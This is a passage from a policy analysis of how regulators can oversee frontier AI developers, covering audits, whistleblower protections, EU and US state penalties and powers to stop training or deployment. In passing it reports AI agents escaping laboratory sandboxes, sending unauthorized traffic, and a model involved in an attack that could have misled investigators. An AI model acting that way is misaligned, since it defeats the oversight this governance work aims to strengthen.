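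**Cooling-off periods** bar officials from joining a company they oversaw for a set time after they leave. There is some evidence that officials favor future employers. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission by Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) mostly found the opposite, perhaps because winning difficult cases impresses future employers.

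Neither study tested a cooling-off rule. A strict one might deter recruits who are already giving up a lot of pay. An agency could reduce this risk by paying former staff during the waiting period and applying the rule only to companies they had personally overseen. Requiring new staff to sell their shares in AI companies seems easier to justify, since it removes an obvious conflict of interest without limiting anyone's next job.

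**Reviews across companies**, like the horizontal examinations in banking, make it harder for an official to accept one company's habits as normal. They have found outliers, but this is only indirect evidence that they reduce regulatory capture, and they would not help an official question a belief that the whole industry shares.

**Peer review** brings in officials from another agency or country. The International Atomic Energy Agency organizes such reviews of national nuclear regulators, but they can miss a lack of independence. In 2007, reviewers judged Japan's nuclear regulator effectively independent of the ministry department that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. Reviewers who visit for a couple of weeks mostly see formal structures,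 so an AI regulator would learn more by giving them a sample of its old cases and asking which ones, if any, they would have decided differently.

The evidence for all four remedies is therefore fairly limited. Rotation and reviews across companies look most promising for AI, partly because a regulator could introduce them without making recruitment harder.

### Can AI tools relieve the shortage?

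Some of the work is too large for staff to do without AI. METR and Redwood received about 1.2 million message-board entries from the Hugging Face attack. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to read them, or about two years of full-time work. An AI model could sort them in far less time and pass the suspicious ones to a specialist. AISI already looks for recruits willing to use AI tools in their daily work.

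These tools save less labour than they seem to, because someone has to catch their mistakes, as METR and Redwood found. A regulator could measure the tools' error rate by planting known problems in the logs, but only the same scarce specialists can design that check.

A regulator's best tools may also come from the companies it is investigating. METR and Redwood, for example, studied the attack with one of the models that had taken part in it, and that model could have misled them. A supplier could raise its prices, withdraw the service, or learn from the queries what the regulator was looking for.

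Using a competitor's model would avoid some of these problems, but it could mean sending one developer's confidential logs to another developer's computers. A regulator could avoid this by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on government machines. Such models are often less capable than the leading commercial ones, but comparing a list of running agents with a list of monitored ones does not require a leading model. For harder analysis, a regulator could run two models from different companies inside its own secure facility and have a person review the cases where they disagree. Officials would also need to check some of the cases where the models agree, because both could make the same mistake.

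## Auditors, compliance staff and whistleblowers

A regulator that cannot hire enough specialists can also rely on people it does not employ. Outside auditors can inspect a developer every year, the company's own compliance staff can catch problems early, and employees can report problems that the others miss. Most of these people depend on the company for their income, so the regulator has to work out when it can trust them.

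### Hiring an auditor in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will make every large frontier developer hire an independent auditor each year. According to DLA Piper (2026), no other AI law in the United States requires outside audits.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's act bars each from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the findings. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that finds too many problems could still lose next year's contract. It is unclear whether free access to a company's models, such as METR had at OpenAI, would count as a financial interest.

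The audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other parts, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. The auditor can see all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes and copies. These materials probably include alert logs. The act does not mention interviews or access to live systems, so an auditor who wanted to watch the monitoring software running might need the company's agreement.

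The auditor then has to report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The act lets the developer keep its redactions even if those officials ask to see the report. To protect its cybersecurity, a developer could redact a finding that one computing cluster has no monitoring, for example, so the state might never read the most important finding. The Attorney General could try to subpoena it.

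The act does not make anyone responsible for checking the auditor. It calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession has none yet for frontier AI safety. Auditors also do not need a licence.

### Registering auditors in California

California took nearly the opposite approach in two laws it enacted on 9 September 2026. They regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

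SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for granting this status and procedures for withdrawing it. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An approved organization can charge the companies it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but does not have to report what it found at any company.

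Earlier drafts gave companies a good reason to volunteer for certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a version that would have made certification a defence against lawsuits over harm, and a later one that would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence. Companies therefore have less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to hire any certifier.

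AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law must register first. Applicants submit their procedures and any certifications but don't have to pass a competence test. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

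The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work and requires their reports to list any gaps in the evidence or access they received, so a reader can see what the company withheld. Auditors also cannot stop their employees from reporting violations to the Attorney General, which would help a junior auditor whose boss had told them to delete a finding. But the report goes to the company, and the state gets no copy. The legislature also dropped a proposed ban on auditors taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

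Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The board knows a lot about conflicts of interest, but probably much less about how to test an AI monitor properly.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that running a register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. Other governments are considering similar systems. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would license the organizations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea. The White House accord also mentions outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

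### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in Gujarat, the same Indian state as the inspection experiment described earlier, shows how much it can matter how auditors are chosen and who pays them. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to test a change to the audits that the state required of its more polluting plants.

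Under the old system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new auditing system. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

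Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. This held even for auditors who worked under both systems at the same time, so the change in incentives probably mattered more than individual honesty. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

| | Illinois audits | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Gujarat's new system |
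|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor?** | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | The regulator, at random |
| **Who pays?** | The developer | The company | A central fund |
| **What does the auditor check?** | Compliance with the main safety duties | Risks of a model or system (SB 813); controls needed to comply with state law (AB 1405) | Pollution |
| **Who reads the report?** | The developer; the state and the public see a redacted copy | The company | The regulator and the plant |
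| **Who checks the auditor?** | Nobody in particular | A state agency, which can withdraw approval or registration | Engineers who repeat some of the measurements |

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change had the largest effect. Smoke is also much easier to measure than safety, and Gujarat had a legal limit to compare it with. An AI auditor who has to decide whether a framework is "adequate" could be too generous, and a second visit would not reveal it.

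Repeat checks could still work for factual findings, such as the share of agents with monitoring on a given day. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten findings and the regulator independently repeats a random fifth of all findings. The chance of catching at least one of the ten is roughly

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

With perhaps five large developers, each audited once a year, a regulator could repeat part of every audit. The company would need to keep its logs until this second check.

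Central payment would also be fairly easy to arrange in Illinois, because the act already charges large developers for the cost of administering it. The legislature could collect audit fees the same way. Random assignment would be harder because few organizations can audit a frontier developer. If there are only three, each knows it will soon audit the same companies again.

### How much an audit can prove

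A clean audit could mean that the auditor tested the company's monitoring, or only that the company described it convincingly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to help readers tell the difference.

At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organization, including its computing hardware, decision records and the models it uses only internally. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company.

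Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would require more access to non-public information and less reliance on the companies' own statements. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so no audit today can rule out deception by a determined company. The Illinois act does not specify how much evidence an auditor needs before concluding that a developer "substantially complied". Stating the level of assurance on each report would help to fill that gap.

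An audit can also go out of date within days. Under the proposal, each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when one of them changed. A finding that every internal agent has a monitor, for example, might lapse as soon as a team replaced the monitoring software. Somebody has to notice the change, so Brundage and colleagues combine periodic audits with automated monitoring of the things that change fastest.

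They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. There is some evidence that its inspections help. Some foreign governments did not let the board inspect auditors in their countries, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors who were subject to inspection with auditors who were not. Those subject to inspection were more likely to report weaknesses in their clients' controls and doubts about their clients' survival.

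Several of the proposal's more than 40 contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and might gain from a larger market for audits. The contributors still take the conflicts of interest in this market seriously. They recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

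### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

A regulator can go further and let the company's own employees do the checking, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done when it certifies new aircraft. The FAA itself used to appoint many of the company engineers who did this work, and they reported to FAA staff. Under the system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

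In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing had evidence of this danger in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the software activating unexpectedly in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

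The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Delegation only partly explains the crashes. Air travel had become much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated a lot of work, and the FAA's own engineers might have made the same mistake with the information Boeing gave them. But the agency had given up much of its ability to notice that this information was incomplete. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and gave those employees more protection from interference by their managers.

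An AI regulator could delegate a lot of routine checking, such as comparing the list of running agents with the list of monitored agents every week. It should keep the decisions about anything new or unusually dangerous, because the company then has the most reason to play down a problem and the regulator has no earlier case for comparison. Only the regulator can decide whether a deviation breaks the law. It also needs to repeat some of the delegated work and, without managers present, speak to the people who did it.

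### Internal audit and compliance officers

Most large companies in other industries also check themselves through an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how AI developers could do the same. The researchers found little evidence that independent checks at these companies extended beyond narrow technical matters to how the companies are run.

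An internal audit team could check three kinds of control:

- **The model.** Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves? These audits give the most direct evidence but go out of date fastest and can hold up a release.
- **The systems around it.** Does the monitoring work, and who can reach the weights? Logging and access controls change more slowly than models, and auditors with ordinary security skills can do much of the work.
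- **Governance.** Who can delay a launch or overrule an objection? These arrangements change least often and cost least to audit.

Audits of the surrounding systems are the most likely to find that a team has switched off its monitor. Gomez and colleagues estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases. They suggest checking different controls at different intervals. They also favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. This would let the company keep its most sensitive information with its own staff.

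The EU's Code of Practice allows this arrangement. It requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assessing how well the company manages severe risks, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. But the results only help if the board acts on them, and the board may care as much about the launch date as the executives do. A regulator that could read the internal audit reports and the board's replies would learn which warnings the company had ignored.

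Compliance officers work closer to daily decisions than internal auditors do. They turn legal duties into procedures, train staff and follow up on problems. A company can create a compliance post without changing much else, as Edelman found with equal-opportunity offices. Other research suggests such a post makes a difference when it comes with authority.

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 US workplaces over three decades. Workplaces that made particular people or committees responsible for diversity saw the broadest increases in the number of women and Black people in management. Diversity training worked better where someone had this responsibility. In banking, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) measured the strength of risk management partly by whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and among the best paid. Banks that scored higher before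 the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Neither study was an experiment, and careful companies may simply be more willing to give such people power.

EU data protection law tries to guarantee some of this authority. It requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management, takes no instructions on how to do the job, and cannot be fired for doing the job properly. A law could give the head of safety at an AI developer the same protections.

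To find out whether a company's safety team has real authority, a regulator could ask for a list of the launches the team tried to delay in the past two years and the outcome of each attempt. Training records would not show this. If the team objected ten times and was overruled every time, it probably has no real authority. If it never objected, it may have had no reason to.

### Making one manager answerable

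After a failure in a large company, each executive can often claim that somebody else was in charge. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016, is meant to prevent this. Regulators approve each senior manager before they start, and a written statement lists that manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

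The evidence on the regime is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the evaluation had no comparison group. Regulators have also punished few senior managers.

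In one of those cases, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and many of them lost access to their accounts. The authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied too much on a supplier's assurances and had not done enough to check that it was ready. An executive who believes that monitoring covers every agent because nobody has said otherwise is making much the same mistake.

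None of the three state AI laws makes a named manager personally answerable in this way, though the Illinois auditor must assess whether the developer has designated senior staff to carry out its duties and given them enough power. A legislature could make one executive answerable for the monitoring of internal agents. That executive would have a personal reason to ask for the alert log, and a regulator would know whom to call. But the threat of being held responsible could make managers avoid putting awkward facts in writing. The named executive might also have the title but not the authority, so the regulator would need to check who can stop a launch.

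### What employees can report

Employees often know about a problem before auditors do. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties as a result.

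The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added protections for AI whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code, and Illinois wrote very similar ones. The EU relies on its general Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which the AI Act extended to cover violations of the Act starting in August 2026.

| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the AI law | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a covered job who can investigate or fix the problem |
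| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | The same, plus the state emergency management agency |
| EU | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a violation through work | A violation of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The company, a national authority or an EU body; the public in limited cases |

In both states, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. In Illinois, the developer does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, which matters when the complaint is about the chief executive.

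The state definition of a covered employee leaves out many people. A safety researcher has protection, but an engineer on a product team who notices that the monitor is off may not, because managing that risk is not part of the engineer's job. Contractors are not protected, although they may do much of the testing. Other laws protect some of these people. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency. New York's labour law also covers many independent contractors and former employees.

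Whistleblowers are harder to protect when the conduct they report is dangerous but lawful. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting reports of danger even when the company has broken no law. But the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with a very high threshold of casualties or damage.

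An alert that went unread for eleven days would rarely meet that standard. The employee would have to argue that the company had violated the AI law by breaking its own framework, so protection could depend on the framework's wording. The report would probably qualify if the company had promised that staff would review alerts within a day, but if it had promised only "appropriate" monitoring, a careful lawyer might advise the employee to keep quiet. Because the company writes the framework, it has some influence over what its employees can safely report.

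New York's labour law is broader than California's SB 53, because it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without requiring a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 does. The EU's wording also covers conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. However, European employment protections may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco who reports an American employer to the AI Office. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators, journalists or outside evaluators among the people the engineer can tell.

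Illinois has a smaller problem that its legislature could easily fix. The act exempts whistleblowers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption cites Section 30, which has nothing to do with whistleblowers, instead of Section 20, which contains their protections. Other exemptions might cover the reports, but someone deciding whether to risk their career would want to be sure of that.

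Protecting whistleblowers works only if someone at the regulator can act on their reports. An official who cannot tell a serious technical complaint from a workplace quarrel may leave both in a queue. Officials also have to avoid exposing the source. If only four people knew that a monitor was off, a request for their team's records on that date would make them the obvious suspects. A regulator that routinely asks every developer for samples of its alert logs could include the relevant week in its next request without giving the company reason to suspect that someone had talked.

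## Orders, stops and penalties

Suppose a regulator confirms a whistleblower's report that a team has switched off the monitor on its AI agents. The agents are still running, so the regulator has to get the company to restore the monitor. It could ask, issue an order, restrict the model, impose a fine or criticize the company publicly. These steps require different amounts of evidence, and a company is more likely to comply after a mild step if it believes a harsher one could follow.

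### From a finding to a repair

The European Commission would probably start by talking to the provider. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with a provider before the Commission requests any measure. If the provider of one of the most advanced models offers to reduce a large-scale risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and take no further action. Under the July procedural rules, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks such a commitment or gave misleading information.

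If dialogue fails, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as documentation. It can also ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

Article 93's wording makes a simple repair hard to order. The first kind of measure does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties for the most advanced models. To have the monitor restored, the Commission would probably need the second kind, which is available only after an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale risk. Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, but EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a recall over one disabled monitor would probably fail in court. Officials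 could instead threaten a fine for breaking the safety duties, since a fine does not require an evaluation.

A recall also has practical limits. A company that offers its model through an API can stop serving it, but nobody can retrieve copies of an open-weight model. Taking a model off the market would not stop the developer's own staff from using it either.

The July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before a full investigation. A developer might challenge this power, because neither Article 93 nor the Act's article on fines mentions such interim measures.

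A regulator can criticise a company publicly long before imposing a penalty. On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scams, as *Meta faces fines* (2026) reports. The case falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission said it wanted Meta to make changes, including verifying advertisers. Regulators have reason to be careful with such announcements, because customers and investors can react before the company has presented its full defence.

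### The pyramid of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite arranged sanctions as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because regulators should use it most often. Warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence loss sit above it, in that order. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up if the firm does not cooperate and moves back down when it does.

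Starting with mild measures and escalating if they fail helps a regulator that cannot tell in advance which firms want to comply. A developer that disabled its monitor by mistake will probably restore it after a phone call, and a large fine might only make its staff more guarded. A developer that ignores the call has shown that it may not want to comply, and the regulator can then respond more harshly.

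The pyramid works only if the top is credible. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a warning has little force if the company knows an order will never follow. Its example is Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The Swiss financial regulator had voiced concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest.

The history of bank supervision suggests that a regulator needs intermediate sanctions it would be willing to use in an ordinary case, as well as severe ones. The legal power to impose a severe sanction is not enough to make companies believe the regulator will use it.

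On paper, the EU has most of the enforcement pyramid. California's AI law has much less, because the next step after receiving reports is to sue for a penalty, and the law creates no licence that the state could suspend. The Attorney General can still negotiate with a company before suing.

### Penalties in the legal texts

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models (Article 101) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, after sending preliminary findings and hearing the provider |
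| EU, AI systems (Article 75c) | The same for most violations, plus daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover | The AI Office, after sending preliminary findings |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, in a civil case that only the Attorney General can bring |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | A court, in a civil case brought by the Attorney General |

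Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model provider for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, giving the Commission false or incomplete information, refusing a requested measure, or refusing access for an evaluation. It must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice.

*Article 75c* also lets the AI Office order the company behind an AI system such as ChatGPT to comply by a deadline, and charge it for each day of delay. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission published draft procedures for these cases on 12 October and planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

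California and New York penalize large developers for the same four violations, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* for California and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* for New York. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither section sets a penalty if they don't.

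In Illinois, the Attorney General will enforce the state's AI law once it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both of the other states reduced their penalties before settling on these amounts. Amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. New York's maximums were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The earlier New York text, which still appears in Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes* (2026), also let the Attorney General ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The amended clause on civil actions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), provides for a civil penalty, though the Attorney General might still seek an injunction under older state law.

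### When a fine deters

A company that counts only money will comply if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the violation.

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion and would gain $300 million by releasing a model three months before its safeguards are ready. Both figures are assumptions. The EU's 3% cap allows a fine of up to

0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion.

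The fine deters the company only if the chance of having to pay it is above $300 million ÷ $1.2 billion, or 25%.

A $1 million penalty could not deter this company, because it would come out $299 million ahead even if punishment were certain. A state could increase the total penalty by counting each day or each agent as a separate violation, but it would have to prove many violations. California would need 301 for the penalties to exceed the gain. New York would need 101, though 11 would have been enough under its original penalties.

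In practice, the EU would probably need a chance well above 25%, because $1.2 billion is the maximum fine. If the Commission usually imposed half of that, the chance would have to exceed 50%. The cap also depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's current turnover.

The chance of a penalty also depends on more than detection. Suppose the regulator discovers half of all violations, can prove 70% of those and is willing to impose a fine in 60% of the cases it can prove. The chance of a penalty is then

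0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 21%,

which is too low to deter the company even with the maximum fine. Raising the regulator's willingness to fine from 60% to 80% would bring the chance to 28%. A regulator could therefore improve deterrence without finding a single additional violation, as long as companies noticed the change.

Daily payments work differently because the regulator has already found the violation and the company is deciding how long to resist. For the same company, 5% of average daily turnover is about $5.5 million, so the payments would exceed the $300 million gain after 55 days. Article 101 mentions periodic payments in its rules for setting an amount, but it only empowers the Commission to fine model providers. The clearest power to impose daily payments is therefore over AI systems.

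The formula leaves out some costs that may matter more to a developer than the fine. A public violation could drive away customers and staff, and people harmed by the model could sue. Losing access to the EU market could be more expensive still. If a developer earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, losing those sales for about six weeks would reduce its revenue by as much as the maximum fine.

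The formula also leaves out harm to everyone else. A fine that cancels the company's gain may be far smaller than the damage, and no fine can undo a mass-casualty attack.

Some violations also happen without anyone weighing the penalty. The engineers who switched off the monitor to meet a deadline probably never thought about fines based on worldwide turnover. A possible fine could still give executives a reason to look for disabled monitors, but only if they expect the regulator to look too.

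### Stopping training or internal use

The laws give regulators little direct authority to stop a developer from training a model or using it in-house. Article 93 covers making a model available on the market, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it poorly describes an agent's escape from a laboratory test.

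The Commission might be able to regulate some internal conduct indirectly. An order to reduce the risks of a model on the market could perhaps also limit its use by the company's own staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also cites people familiar with the Commission's plans as saying that escapes during tests could count as a failure of risk assessment, despite the research exemption. Neither argument would clearly let officials halt the training of a new model.

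New York came closest to a ban on dangerous releases. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large companies from deploying a model that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* describes the version enacted that December in similar terms. The penalty clause that replaced it in 2026 does not list deploying such a model as a violation. The original ban applied to deployment, so it might not have stopped a training run.

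State prosecutors can still ask a court for an injunction under general law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks court-ordered changes, and an order could cover the company's internal tests if the judge found that they endangered the public. This route takes time, and before issuing a temporary order, a judge would weigh the state's chance of winning and the harm each side might suffer before the trial.

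Soares reports that US lawmakers have also proposed that developers build a way to suspend or shut down their models. A law would still have to specify who can order a company to use it.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes that an independent outside team work inside each frontier developer, with employee-level access and money from a fund that all participating developers pay into. The team could stop the developer from starting a training run above a set amount of computation, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. Whoever holds this power would not report to the chief executive.

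The team would first take a concern to a named senior employee, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose setting this up by contract, because companies could sign one before legislatures act. But a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country, so they think lasting oversight needs a law.

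Under the proposal, each developer would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. The developer would commit to finishing certain checks before its next major step. A growing gap between the two times could show that a company was starting new models before anyone had dealt with problems in the last one, although neither time measures safety and a long review can be a bad one. In the OpenAI case, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

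### Evidence and appeals

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a stop needs rules on evidence, but leave the standard open. One way to set it would be to allow a stop when

chance of harm × size of harm > cost of the stop.

Suppose a stop costs the developer $10 million a day and would certainly prevent an accident causing $1 billion of damage. A 14-day stop costs $140 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 14%. A 90-day stop costs $900 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 90%. These invented figures show why an official could reasonably order a short stop on fairly weak evidence but need much stronger evidence to extend it. If the possible damage were $10 billion, the thresholds would fall to 1.4% and 9%.

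Nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster with much confidence, so a law could rely on facts an inspector can check, such as an agent found outside its sandbox, a monitor still off after the repair deadline, or a company refusing to hand over its logs. These facts show that the company has lost control of something or is preventing officials from finding out whether it has, though they don't prove that a disaster is coming.

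Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight leaves regulators poorly equipped to intervene in AI agents' actions. An agent can cause harm within minutes, so an official with legal authority to stop it would still depend on the company's alerts and shutdown controls.

A company needs a quick way to challenge a mistaken stop. *Who Can Say No?* suggests a fast right of appeal and a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, so others could review them.

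The EU's existing appeals are slower. The EU Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. For other decisions, it mainly decides whether the Commission acted lawfully. Filing a case does not suspend the decision, so a company that wants to keep selling a restricted model must ask the court for a temporary suspension.

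### The case against a power to stop

The most obvious objection to stop orders is that officials will sometimes be wrong. Interrupting a large training run can waste money and delay useful products, and officials may never learn whether the model would have caused harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a low threshold for intervening would disrupt safe work, while a high one would allow dangerous work to continue.

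A stop could also make the world less safe. If a regulator halts a careful developer, a careless competitor may take the lead. *Who Can Say No?* partly addresses this risk by proposing that stops on training and release become binding only after a set number of developers have signed up, but developers outside the agreement could continue. Stopping a model might also interrupt defensive work, such as security teams' use of it to find software flaws before attackers do.

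A government official who can halt a company's most valuable project at short notice could use the threat to punish political opponents or extract favours. Giving this power to a private supervisor would reduce the danger, but voters would have little control over the supervisor.

Little direct evidence supports the proposal. It draws on fifty older mechanisms, such as football referees and quarantine for ships, which the paper treats as principles rather than proof. The paper also discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

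These objections are strongest against long stops based on predictions about what a model might do, and weaker against a short stop after agents have left their sandbox, since a responsible company would want to shut those agents down anyway. A legislature could start with that narrow power, require written reasons for each stop, and have the stop expire within days unless a judge extended it.

### Why regulators hold back

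A high maximum fine does not ensure that regulators impose fines. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover since 2018. The privacy group noyb calculated from official statistics that only about 1.3% of cases before national data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. Many of the other cases were probably minor or were settled, and noyb files complaints itself, but the figure is still low.

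The large cases were slow. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States in 2013. Ireland's regulator planned not to fine Meta over such transfers, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, overruled that plan, and the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023.

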